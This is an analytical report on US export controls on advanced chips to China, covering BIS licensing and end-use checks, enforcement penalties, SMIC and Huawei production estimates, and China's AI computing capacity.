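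GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, the reply of December 2024, covers the questions unevenly.

| What the senators asked about | What GAO reported |
|---|---|
| BIS's progress and difficulties with the rules | A full account of the steps BIS took |
| Cooperation between US agencies on enforcement | Each agency's role, but not how well they worked together |
| Allies' help in stopping diversion | Meetings and agreements, but no measure of the help |
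| Allies' own export controls | Companies' complaints that some partners had similar rules and others had none |
| Companies' difficulties in complying | Ten kinds of difficulty and six kinds of response from BIS |

GAO's evidence came mostly from people with a stake in the rules. It analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and interviewed officials from seven departments, four chip companies, two industry associations and a lawyer who advised the companies. Companies complained that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways, and that foreign competitors did not face the same limits. BIS told GAO that it had clarified definitions, published answers to common questions and created exceptions for some sales.

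BIS officials also said that companies were generally complying, since they were submitting licence applications in line with the rules. This is weak evidence, because a company that evades the rules does not apply for a licence.

GAO said it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". According to its summary page, GAO left enforcement and cooperation with foreign partners to a separate report.

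### Licences: approvals, conditions and denials

BIS's licensing staff barely grew over a decade while their workload rose by half. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the part of BIS that reviews licences and writes rules had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024. It processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023.

BIS as a whole grew from 403 to 585 positions, and its budget roughly doubled, a 52% increase after inflation. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries, which is separate from export control work. Enforcement gained 76 positions, for a total of 247. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) describes funding for BIS's core export control work as essentially flat since 2010 after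 inflation. GAO's figures differ partly because they cover the whole bureau, including the new office, and start from a later year.

These figures don't show how many people BIS needs. The bureau last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016, and officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. They shared a 2024 staffing assessment with GAO, but not the model behind it. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS asked Congress for another $132 million for fiscal year 2026, partly to hire almost 200 special agents and 18 officers to check on exports abroad.

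The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications and often ask for conditions on a sale. Defense officials identified seven licences from which they said BIS had dropped conditions the agencies had already agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases. It said the conditions on three of those licences repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses outside the application. Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents. Seven cases are far too few to establish a general practice, but they show why the final licence is a better source than the agencies' agreement for what a Chinese buyer was allowed to do.

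The reviewing agencies also struggled to get BIS's background reports on foreign buyers because BIS kept them on a classified website that few agency staff could open. Some officials told GAO they had recommended denying a licence simply to trigger the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. A recommendation to deny therefore doesn't always mean the agency opposed the sale.

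GAO recommended that Commerce plan its workforce, give the other agencies access to the relevant information, consult them before changing conditions and agree on written guidance. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO lists all four as still open.

The Commerce Department's inspector general has also checked whether BIS approved licences for China that it should have refused. The inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the sample was random, the error rate could still be as high as about 4%, or roughly 700 licences.

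A bigger limitation is that the review period ended a week before BIS issued the October 2022 rule, so the sample contains no decisions made under the present chip controls. The review also tested only whether BIS followed its own rules. BIS could follow them perfectly and still license the export of a great deal of technology to China, as it did for SMIC and Huawei in those years.

The inspector general was less satisfied with BIS's oversight of an exemption that took effect in October 2022. It lets American companies share controlled chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. BIS and other agencies had reasoned that requiring a licence could hurt innovation, and that companies already had good reason to guard their secrets. The inspector general accepted the exemption but objected that BIS had no programme to check whether companies' safeguards worked.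 BIS had declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk, apparently because it considered those safeguards and its own outreach sufficient.

The number of licences approved is a poor guide to the volume of trade. An approved sale may never happen. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports a House committee's count of approvals over six months, which is an upper limit on deliveries under those licences. A licence can also cover one machine or thousands of chips.

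A licence denial stops one seller from making one sale. The buyer may then turn to a smuggler, rent computing power abroad, buy from Huawei or settle for a weaker chip that needs no licence. To find out whether the buyer went without chips, an assessor would have to follow that company's later purchases, which BIS's licensing files do not cover. Many exporters won't bother to apply under a presumption of denial, so a very strict control may produce hardly any denials.

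According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. That is a steep fall even allowing for the shorter period. But these figures cover only listed companies, and BIS approved H20 sales to other Chinese buyers during the same months.

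Licence records don't include sales that the exporter believed were free of controls. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. FDD, a Washington think tank, infers in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms had already sold such chips without licences, possibly for more than a year. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Settling the matter would take sales and shipping records.

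### Checks on buyers in China

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer. BIS can make one before it decides on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. It rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

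The most recent evidence on checks in China comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, published in June 2026. The auditors counted the checks BIS had approved on goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
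| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Over the five years this comes to 642 checks, or about one for every 14,600 exports. This rate understates how closely BIS checks risky exports, because the total includes exports of every kind and BIS tries to pick the risky ones. BIS told the Senate subcommittee that about 25% of its checks worldwide ended as unfavourable or unverified. This figure can't be used as the share of all exports that are diverted, because BIS did not choose the shipments at random and some of the unverified buyers may have done nothing wrong.

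American officers can inspect a Chinese company only if China's commerce ministry agrees to the visit, which gives the company time to prepare. In October 2022 BIS warned that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments kept blocking checks, and China lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. Both probably contributed to the jump in checks in 2023, so the yearly totals reflect Beijing's cooperation as well as BIS's effort.

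BIS is also short of people for this work. In 2024 it had 11 export control officers to cover the whole world, based in nine countries, with posts in China and Hong Kong. A travelling team visited countries outside the officers' regions only every two or three years. The Senate subcommittee cites a former BIS official who told House staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

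Even a successful visit provides limited evidence about AI chips. An officer who finds the right number of processors in a data centre can confirm where they were that day, but not what models they train, who rents time on them or whether the owner will later move them. Checks in China are also unlikely to catch smuggled chips, because the export papers usually name a buyer in another country.

The June audit found that BIS had not properly followed up many of the checks it did approve. In its case system, 99 of the 642 were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The inspector general blacked out the types of goods in the public version at BIS's request, so readers cannot tell whether any were chips. The other 76 were past the deadline for closing them, half by more than a year. As a result, BIS staff failed to open preliminary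 investigations in five cases, and in 13 they did not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot alert staff to overdue checks.

BIS accepted the audit's two recommendations, to monitor end-use checks until they are closed and to report on them regularly to the head of enforcement. But it disputed the inspector general's conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China and Hong Kong. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler replied that the checks were only one part of enforcement, and that the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the previous one. The inspector general agreed with the first point but called the checks BIS's primary way of verifying that exports are not diverted.

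BIS fairly objects that the conclusion is too broad, since the auditors did not examine the bureau's criminal investigations or seizures of shipments. The missed follow-ups are still serious, because a check has little value if a bad result has no consequences for the buyer. But they do not measure how much technology was diverted, and the public version of the audit does not break down the 642 results.

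### Company compliance and penalties

Most enforcement happens inside companies, which have to screen their own customers. In 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments screened theirs, after investigators kept finding the companies' chips in Russian weapons. In a September report, the majority staff, who worked for the Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the companies' efforts "abjectly lacking". None of the four fully followed BIS's recommended practices, which are voluntary. In a second report that December, the subcommittee criticised BIS for reviewing the compliance plans of only four chip-related companies between October 2021 and May 2024.

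These reports are stronger evidence about Russia than about China. Ordinary chips pass through many distributors, whereas AI servers cost far more and have fewer possible buyers. Nvidia was also not among the four companies. The majority staff nevertheless concluded that the chip controls on both countries had been ineffective. For Russia, they cited trade data showing that imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. For China, they relied on press reports of smuggling and workarounds, chiefly a New York Times investigation. The press reports are good evidence that chips got through, but they can't be used to compare China's supply with what it would have been without the controls.

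BIS officials defended the agency's voluntary approach, telling the subcommittee that manufacturers and distributors work too differently for a single regulation and that companies respond faster to a request than to a new rule. The staff's records partly support this, since all four companies acted quickly when BIS asked for something specific. The staff replied that companies of this size should have acted without being asked.

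BIS also said it lacked money and good software, and the subcommittee agreed. Subcommittee staff watched BIS employees use a licensing database built on systems from 2006. A search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated", so several analysts would run overlapping searches and merge the spreadsheets to get a complete answer. BIS estimated that modernisation would cost $100 million. Anyone using these records to reconstruct China's purchases would have the same difficulties.

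The subcommittee's other complaint was that fines were too small. Since then they have risen sharply. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and 162 indictments, up from 112. It presents the increase as proof of stronger enforcement. That may be right, but the number of cases depends on two things:

**cases = violations × share that investigators detect and pursue**

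As a hypothetical example, suppose companies commit 1,000 violations in a year and investigators pursue 2% of them, or 20 cases. If there are 30 cases the next year, violations may have risen to 1,500 with investigators still pursuing 2%, or fallen to 500 with investigators pursuing 6%.

There is some independent evidence of greater effort. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Penalty totals are a poor measure of the trend, though, because one large case can dominate a year. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. Without that case, the total would have been about $13 million, not much more than the $10 million in 2024.

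Penalties also come long after the violations. The research company Kharon describes the large penalties of early 2026 as the product of long-running investigations, nearly all of them into sales to SMIC. The $252 million penalty that BIS imposed on Applied Materials that February is firm evidence that controlled equipment went to a company on the Entity List, but it does not show that such sales were increasing in 2026.

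Many of BIS's criminal cases do not involve chips. The 65 people and companies convicted in fiscal year 2025 include defendants who sent firearms to Mexico and one who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle operation. An assessor would need to separate out the chip cases and sort them by shipment date.

In its annual report, BIS credits the controls with a "positive impact" on national security because they ensured that sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". Yet the same report describes an indictment over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Its list of achievements for 2025 includes the restriction on the H20 but not BIS's approval of H20 sales that August. BIS gives no estimate of how many controlled chips China obtained, how many it made, or how much the controls delayed its military or its AI developers.

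BIS's unpublished files may contain more about where particular shipments went. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a legal power to demand information about how the AI chip controls are enforced, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a statement from the committee's Democratic side. BIS's files could help establish a minimum for the number of chips that got past the controls. Estimating China's total supply also requires evidence from outside BIS, including evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

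## Chinese chip production: teardowns, equipment imports and output estimates

SMIC and Huawei reveal little about how many advanced chips they make or how many they discard. Outsiders therefore take finished products apart, track shipments of chipmaking machines through customs records, read the financial accounts of the companies that sell the machines, and model chip output from factory capacity. Estimates for 2026 suggest that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. It is much less clear how many of Huawei's parts come from Chinese factories, which matters most for judging the controls.

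### Taking chips apart

To identify how a factory made a chip, a laboratory cuts through the layers, photographs them with an electron microscope and measures the wires and transistors. SMIC had not published a roadmap naming its latest processes when Huawei released the Kirin 9030, a phone processor. Some observers guessed that SMIC had used a 5-nanometre (nm) process, others a 6 nm process or an improved version of its older 7 nm one, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* recounts. (These names label generations of technology and no longer match any length on the chip.) TechInsights, which specialises in such teardowns, identified the process as N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7 nm technology. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places the process well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

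A second teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), measured the spacing of N+3's finest wires at 32.5 nm, about 10% tighter than in Intel's newest laptop processors. The team, which works for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called this comparison true but cherry-picked. In overall transistor density, N+3 only matches TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The research group Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches 224 million.

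SMIC has still advanced without EUV machines since 2023, when it was making an earlier generation of 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones. It relies on DUV multi-patterning for N+3's finest layers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expected this to cause "significant yield challenges", meaning that many of the chips would not work. A teardown cannot measure yield, because the chip in a finished phone has already passed its tests.

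### From wafers to processors

A factory makes chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Analysts estimate output with a simple formula:

**processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor**

Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, since one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects are scattered at random:

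**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, a 70% yield on a Huawei phone die of 137 square millimetres. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At this defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. So would 35% of the dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI processor for 2026, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, its best processor of 2025.

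The next input is the number of wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, forecasts that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Only a fairly small share goes to Ascend dies, because phone chips are smaller and more profitable to make. If that share is one sixth, Ascend dies get 10,000 wafers a month. About 143 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on a wafer, allowing for waste around the edge, so SMIC would make 17.2 million dies a year, including defective ones.

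| Yield | Working dies | Ascend 950 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |
| 20% | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 35% | 6.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 60% | 10.3 million | 5.1 million |

The result varies twelvefold with yield alone, and the range is realistic. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), cites yields of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips and 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

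The share of SMIC's wafers that goes to Ascend is also a guess, and doubling it would double every number in the table. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 will therefore mostly become processors in 2027, so multiplying December's monthly capacity by twelve would overstate the year's output.

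At the defect rate above, a wafer gives about 14 working dies of the 910C's size but about 50 of the 950's, which may be why Huawei made its dies smaller. Smaller dies can partly make up for poor equipment, though each processor then has less silicon to calculate with.

### Dies from Taiwan

In October 2024, researchers opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, four years after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered nearly three million of these dies as if they were its own product and diverted them to Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. It also describes a teardown of the 910C, the 910B's successor, that found dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

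This supply makes Huawei's sales a poor guide to what SMIC can produce. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two, so the processors for both years required between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC could have covered all of them, even with considerable losses in packaging, though by the same account SMIC also supplied some.

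The US government's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes the official number as Huawei's "indigenous" manufacturing. If officials counted only processors with Chinese-made dies, the two figures measure different things. That probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had the capacity for far more than 200,000 and called the official number badly wrong. Huawei's production targets for 2025 and 2026 also include dies it already had in stock, according to press reporting reposted by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. INR would need to know where and when factories made the dies, and how many processors Huawei sold.

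The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to check more carefully who is ordering chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected in its April 2026 report that Chinese designers not yet approved by BIS can still order certain chips from foreign foundries if the chips have few enough transistors. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei has continued to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. If so, those orders free up space on SMIC's lines for Ascend dies.

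### Memory, and Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It based the estimate on the memory available to Huawei because it considers memory scarcer than processor dies.

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
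| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these processors depend on foreign HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Half use ordinary memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for the first stage of answering a user's request, when the model processes the prompt and memory speed matters less.

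Most of the foreign HBM reached China legally. BIS announced its HBM control on December 2, 2024, and companies had until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese buyers acquired a total of about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei was still using up this stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

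In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than one million Ascend processors in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 processors, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. Their forecast for the total now looks too low, mainly because Huawei designed a processor that didn't need HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. They may be right about the quality of such processors, but the number of processors made will still nearly double in 2026.

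The estimates of Chinese HBM are less independent than they appear. Epoch AI built its model on SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, sets aside for HBM. Epoch AI treated those figures as year-end rates and allowed five months from wafer to finished processor. These two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

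Recent reporting suggests that even this may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3, a generation that Western firms already sell, in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping what it calls its own HBM, without naming the supplier. The 240,000 processors in Epoch AI's table would need about 960,000 HBM stacks. Either a Chinese company makes more HBM than is publicly known, or Huawei gets more from abroad, or it will finish fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimates. A teardown of a 950DT could help determine which.

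The Ascend 950 processes data about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. On BIS's measure, total processing performance, it scores about 8,000 (2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers). That is half the score of Nvidia's H200, and the newer B300 scores about 54,000. The gap is smaller in memory speed, which may matter more for running finished models. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and the B300 moves 8.

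Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty range. These figures are based on the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more processors, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, but it doesn't publish the network measurements needed to judge how well they work together. The estimates compare the two companies' output, not the total computing power of their countries.

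### Machines from abroad

Customs records show, often within weeks, the value of the chipmaking machines entering China and the country they came from. They rarely show which factory received a machine, and a Dutch machine that travels through another country may appear as that country's export. Equipment makers report sales by region, but usually not by customer.

The House Select Committee on the CCP got around this by asking the five largest suppliers for their customer data. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in their 2024 financial years, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for 39% of their revenue. The committee did not look for illegal sales or accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

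The total does not show how much equipment went into advanced production, because Chinese firms were also building many factories for older chips. ASML's sales are more informative. This table gives China's share of the number of lithography machines that ASML sold.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

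Immersion machines print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped exports to China of ASML's three best immersion models. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero by 2024. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled, because the United States restricted it only for certain advanced factories. The 1980i can also make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently. The Dutch ban stopped the sales it covered, but Chinese chipmakers could still buy an acceptable substitute from ASML.

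Some of this buying was stockpiling. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match a new American control, and sometimes never do. In the meantime, Chinese firms place rush orders for years' worth of machines. CXMT bought heavily in 2024 because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List, but BIS did not. The April 2026 report repeats the committee's 2024 sales figures, so it can't show whether imports fell after the stockpiling ended.

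### Affiliates, servicing and allied rules

American controls on named companies reduced American sales to them. Between 2022 and 2024, the three US suppliers' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56%, to $786 million. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts three lists as restricted lists, including a Pentagon list of military companies that does not by itself block exports. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed companies more than tripled as a share of their revenue. In 2024, those sales were $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron.

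Not all of the $4.2 billion was business that Americans lost to allies. No American company makes competing lithography machines, so most of what ASML sold to Chinese buyers had no American alternative. Tokyo Electron, however, competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam.

Chinese buyers could also use companies that BIS had not yet listed. Lam's sales to restricted customers fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while it sold about $2 billion more to companies that were put on a restricted list only later. The committee suspects that the new customers were replacing the old ones. Several had close ties to one another. An investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which BIS listed in December 2024, as well as a chipmaker listed two years earlier and the toolmaker SiCarrier. This evidence fits the committee's suspicion, but new factories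 also buy most of their machines at the start, so Lam's sales to them might have jumped anyway.

The committee wants Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act, which would extend the restrictions on a listed company to its majority-owned subsidiaries. The Act would not cover a sister company if the parent they share is not listed. CXMT has such a sister company, which buys from all five suppliers.

Between 2021 and 2024, after BIS listed SMIC, two suppliers applied for 262 licences to sell to SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27. The rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thought it very unlikely that the approved machines were for advanced chips.

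Machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers for years after they are sold. BIS forbids Americans to service machines in China's advanced factories without a licence, but US allies have no equally broad ban. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This complicates the claim by Tom's Hardware that SMIC developed N+3 with some Chinese tools and equipment it had bought before 2022, because the older equipment may have been upgraded since regulators allowed its sale.

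The Netherlands and Japan, like the United States, restrict sales of certain machines to the whole of China. The rules differ more on equipment that can make both old and advanced chips. American companies need a licence to sell this equipment to listed firms, but Dutch and Japanese companies usually do not. The foreign direct product rule could close this gap, but BIS exempts 33 countries from it, including the Netherlands and Japan. According to SemiAnalysis, the Dutch and Japanese governments also do not control the re-export of their countries' machines from third countries.

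In April 2026 the committee backed the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of essential chipmaking machines to all of China and treat servicing machines in advanced factories there as a violation. The State and Commerce Departments would first have to ask allies to do the same, and could then extend American rules to the allies' companies. The committee cited Huali as an example, a Shanghai chipmaker that Reuters said was preparing a 7 nm line. Neither the United States nor its allies had restricted the factory at the time, and it may have all the machines it needs before they agree that it is advanced.

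### Chinese-made machines

Chinese suppliers are gaining market share in most kinds of equipment. Their share of the machines that Chinese chipmakers use rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Chinese press reports cited in the April report. The committee's earlier report put their share of the domestic market at 6% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. The two series may measure different things, but both rose.

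Lithography is the exception. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015 called for domestically made immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. By October 2025, China had produced neither in a commercially usable form, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A SiCarrier subsidiary had reportedly built a prototype DUV machine, which SMIC was testing. A prototype shows that engineers can print a pattern, but a factory needs a machine that does so thousands of times a day with almost no errors. The optics are especially difficult to make, and even ASML relies on a single supplier for them, the German company Zeiss. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

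Huawei plans to make progress without them by stacking two layers of circuits, first in phone chips in 2026 and then in Ascends in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines this requires. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The rise is consistent with Huawei's plan, but Besi's figures do not show who bought the machines or for what purpose. Bonding does not fix defects in the dies, and a stack is useless if either layer fails. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would.

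### Chip controls and equipment controls compared

The best evidence that equipment controls work concerns EUV machines, which the Dutch government has kept out of China since 2019. Seven years later, the wires in SMIC's best chips still show the marks of repeated DUV exposure. SMIC's process has half the transistor density of the one TSMC uses for Nvidia, poor yields and a production cycle more than twice as long. By contrast, governments restricted DUV machines late and only in part, and China bought record numbers of them. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that controls work when they cover the whole country. It is uncertain how well SMIC would have used EUV, but since only one company sells the machines, there are few explanations for the shortage other than the controls.

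Critics of the equipment controls can point to the $38 billion. In 2024, with controls in force, China bought far more machines than it had in 2022, and SMIC improved its process. The committee says China's advanced capacity has grown only a little since 2020, but SemiAnalysis estimated it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 80,000 in 2027. If that is right, the controls have made SMIC's advanced chips worse and more expensive but have not stopped it from making many of them. The controls may also have helped Chinese toolmakers find customers. The committee replies that Beijing was already giving its toolmakers as much money as they could use.

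Controls on chips and memory can reduce production sooner, because a missing component stops production once stocks run out. The 950PR is good evidence that this is happening, because Huawei probably would not have halved the memory speed of half its processors if it could have bought enough HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing also asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks and did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, though it may have asked only for what it thought it could get.

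Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but expected only about 300,000 without foreign supplies. The difference greatly overstates the control's effect. Five million 910Cs would need about 40 million HBM stacks, three times what Chinese buyers had stockpiled, in a year when all three big suppliers said they could not meet demand. Even Nvidia plans to put less memory on its next flagship chip because of the shortage.

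The case against the chip controls is that China obtained 2.9 million forbidden dies and 13 million stacks of memory before the shortage began, which gave Huawei about two years. The controls on Nvidia's chips also created the opening for Chinese suppliers that BIS had foreseen in 2023. By June 2026, Deng expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026).

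For 2026, the evidence that controls reduced Huawei's output is stronger for the memory control than for any equipment control except the one on EUV. How long the memory control stays effective depends on the equipment controls. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028, partly by using machines it stockpiled before 2025 and Japanese machines it could still buy. Based on that forecast, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

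## Chinese AI: computing power and model performance

Chinese AI developers use Huawei chips, along with Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Even so, recent estimates put American computing power at about seven times China's. But the best Chinese models trail the best American models sold to the public by only about three to nine months. Supporters of the controls tend to cite the hardware gap, while critics tend to cite the model gap. Both figures are rough, and they conflict less than they seem to.

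### Counting computing power

Researchers usually convert chips into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)**

Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5. An H800 counts as a full H100 because Nvidia slowed only its links to other chips. If the roughly one million downgraded Nvidia chips that China imported in 2024 were all H20s, they would add up to only about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

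In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so they used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They excluded one zone of the campus, where the buildings had little cooling, and estimated a total of 286 megawatts for the remaining four buildings.

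They then checked which buildings were running. In one image the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry on the campus, also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts.

Satellite images don't show which chips Horinger contains, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between a sale and the chip's first use. They estimated that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

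The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger could have from 3% to 12% of its capacity. At the top of the range, Colossus 2 would still have at least eight times Horinger's capacity, so the finding of a large gap is fairly solid even though the method relies on counting cooling towers.

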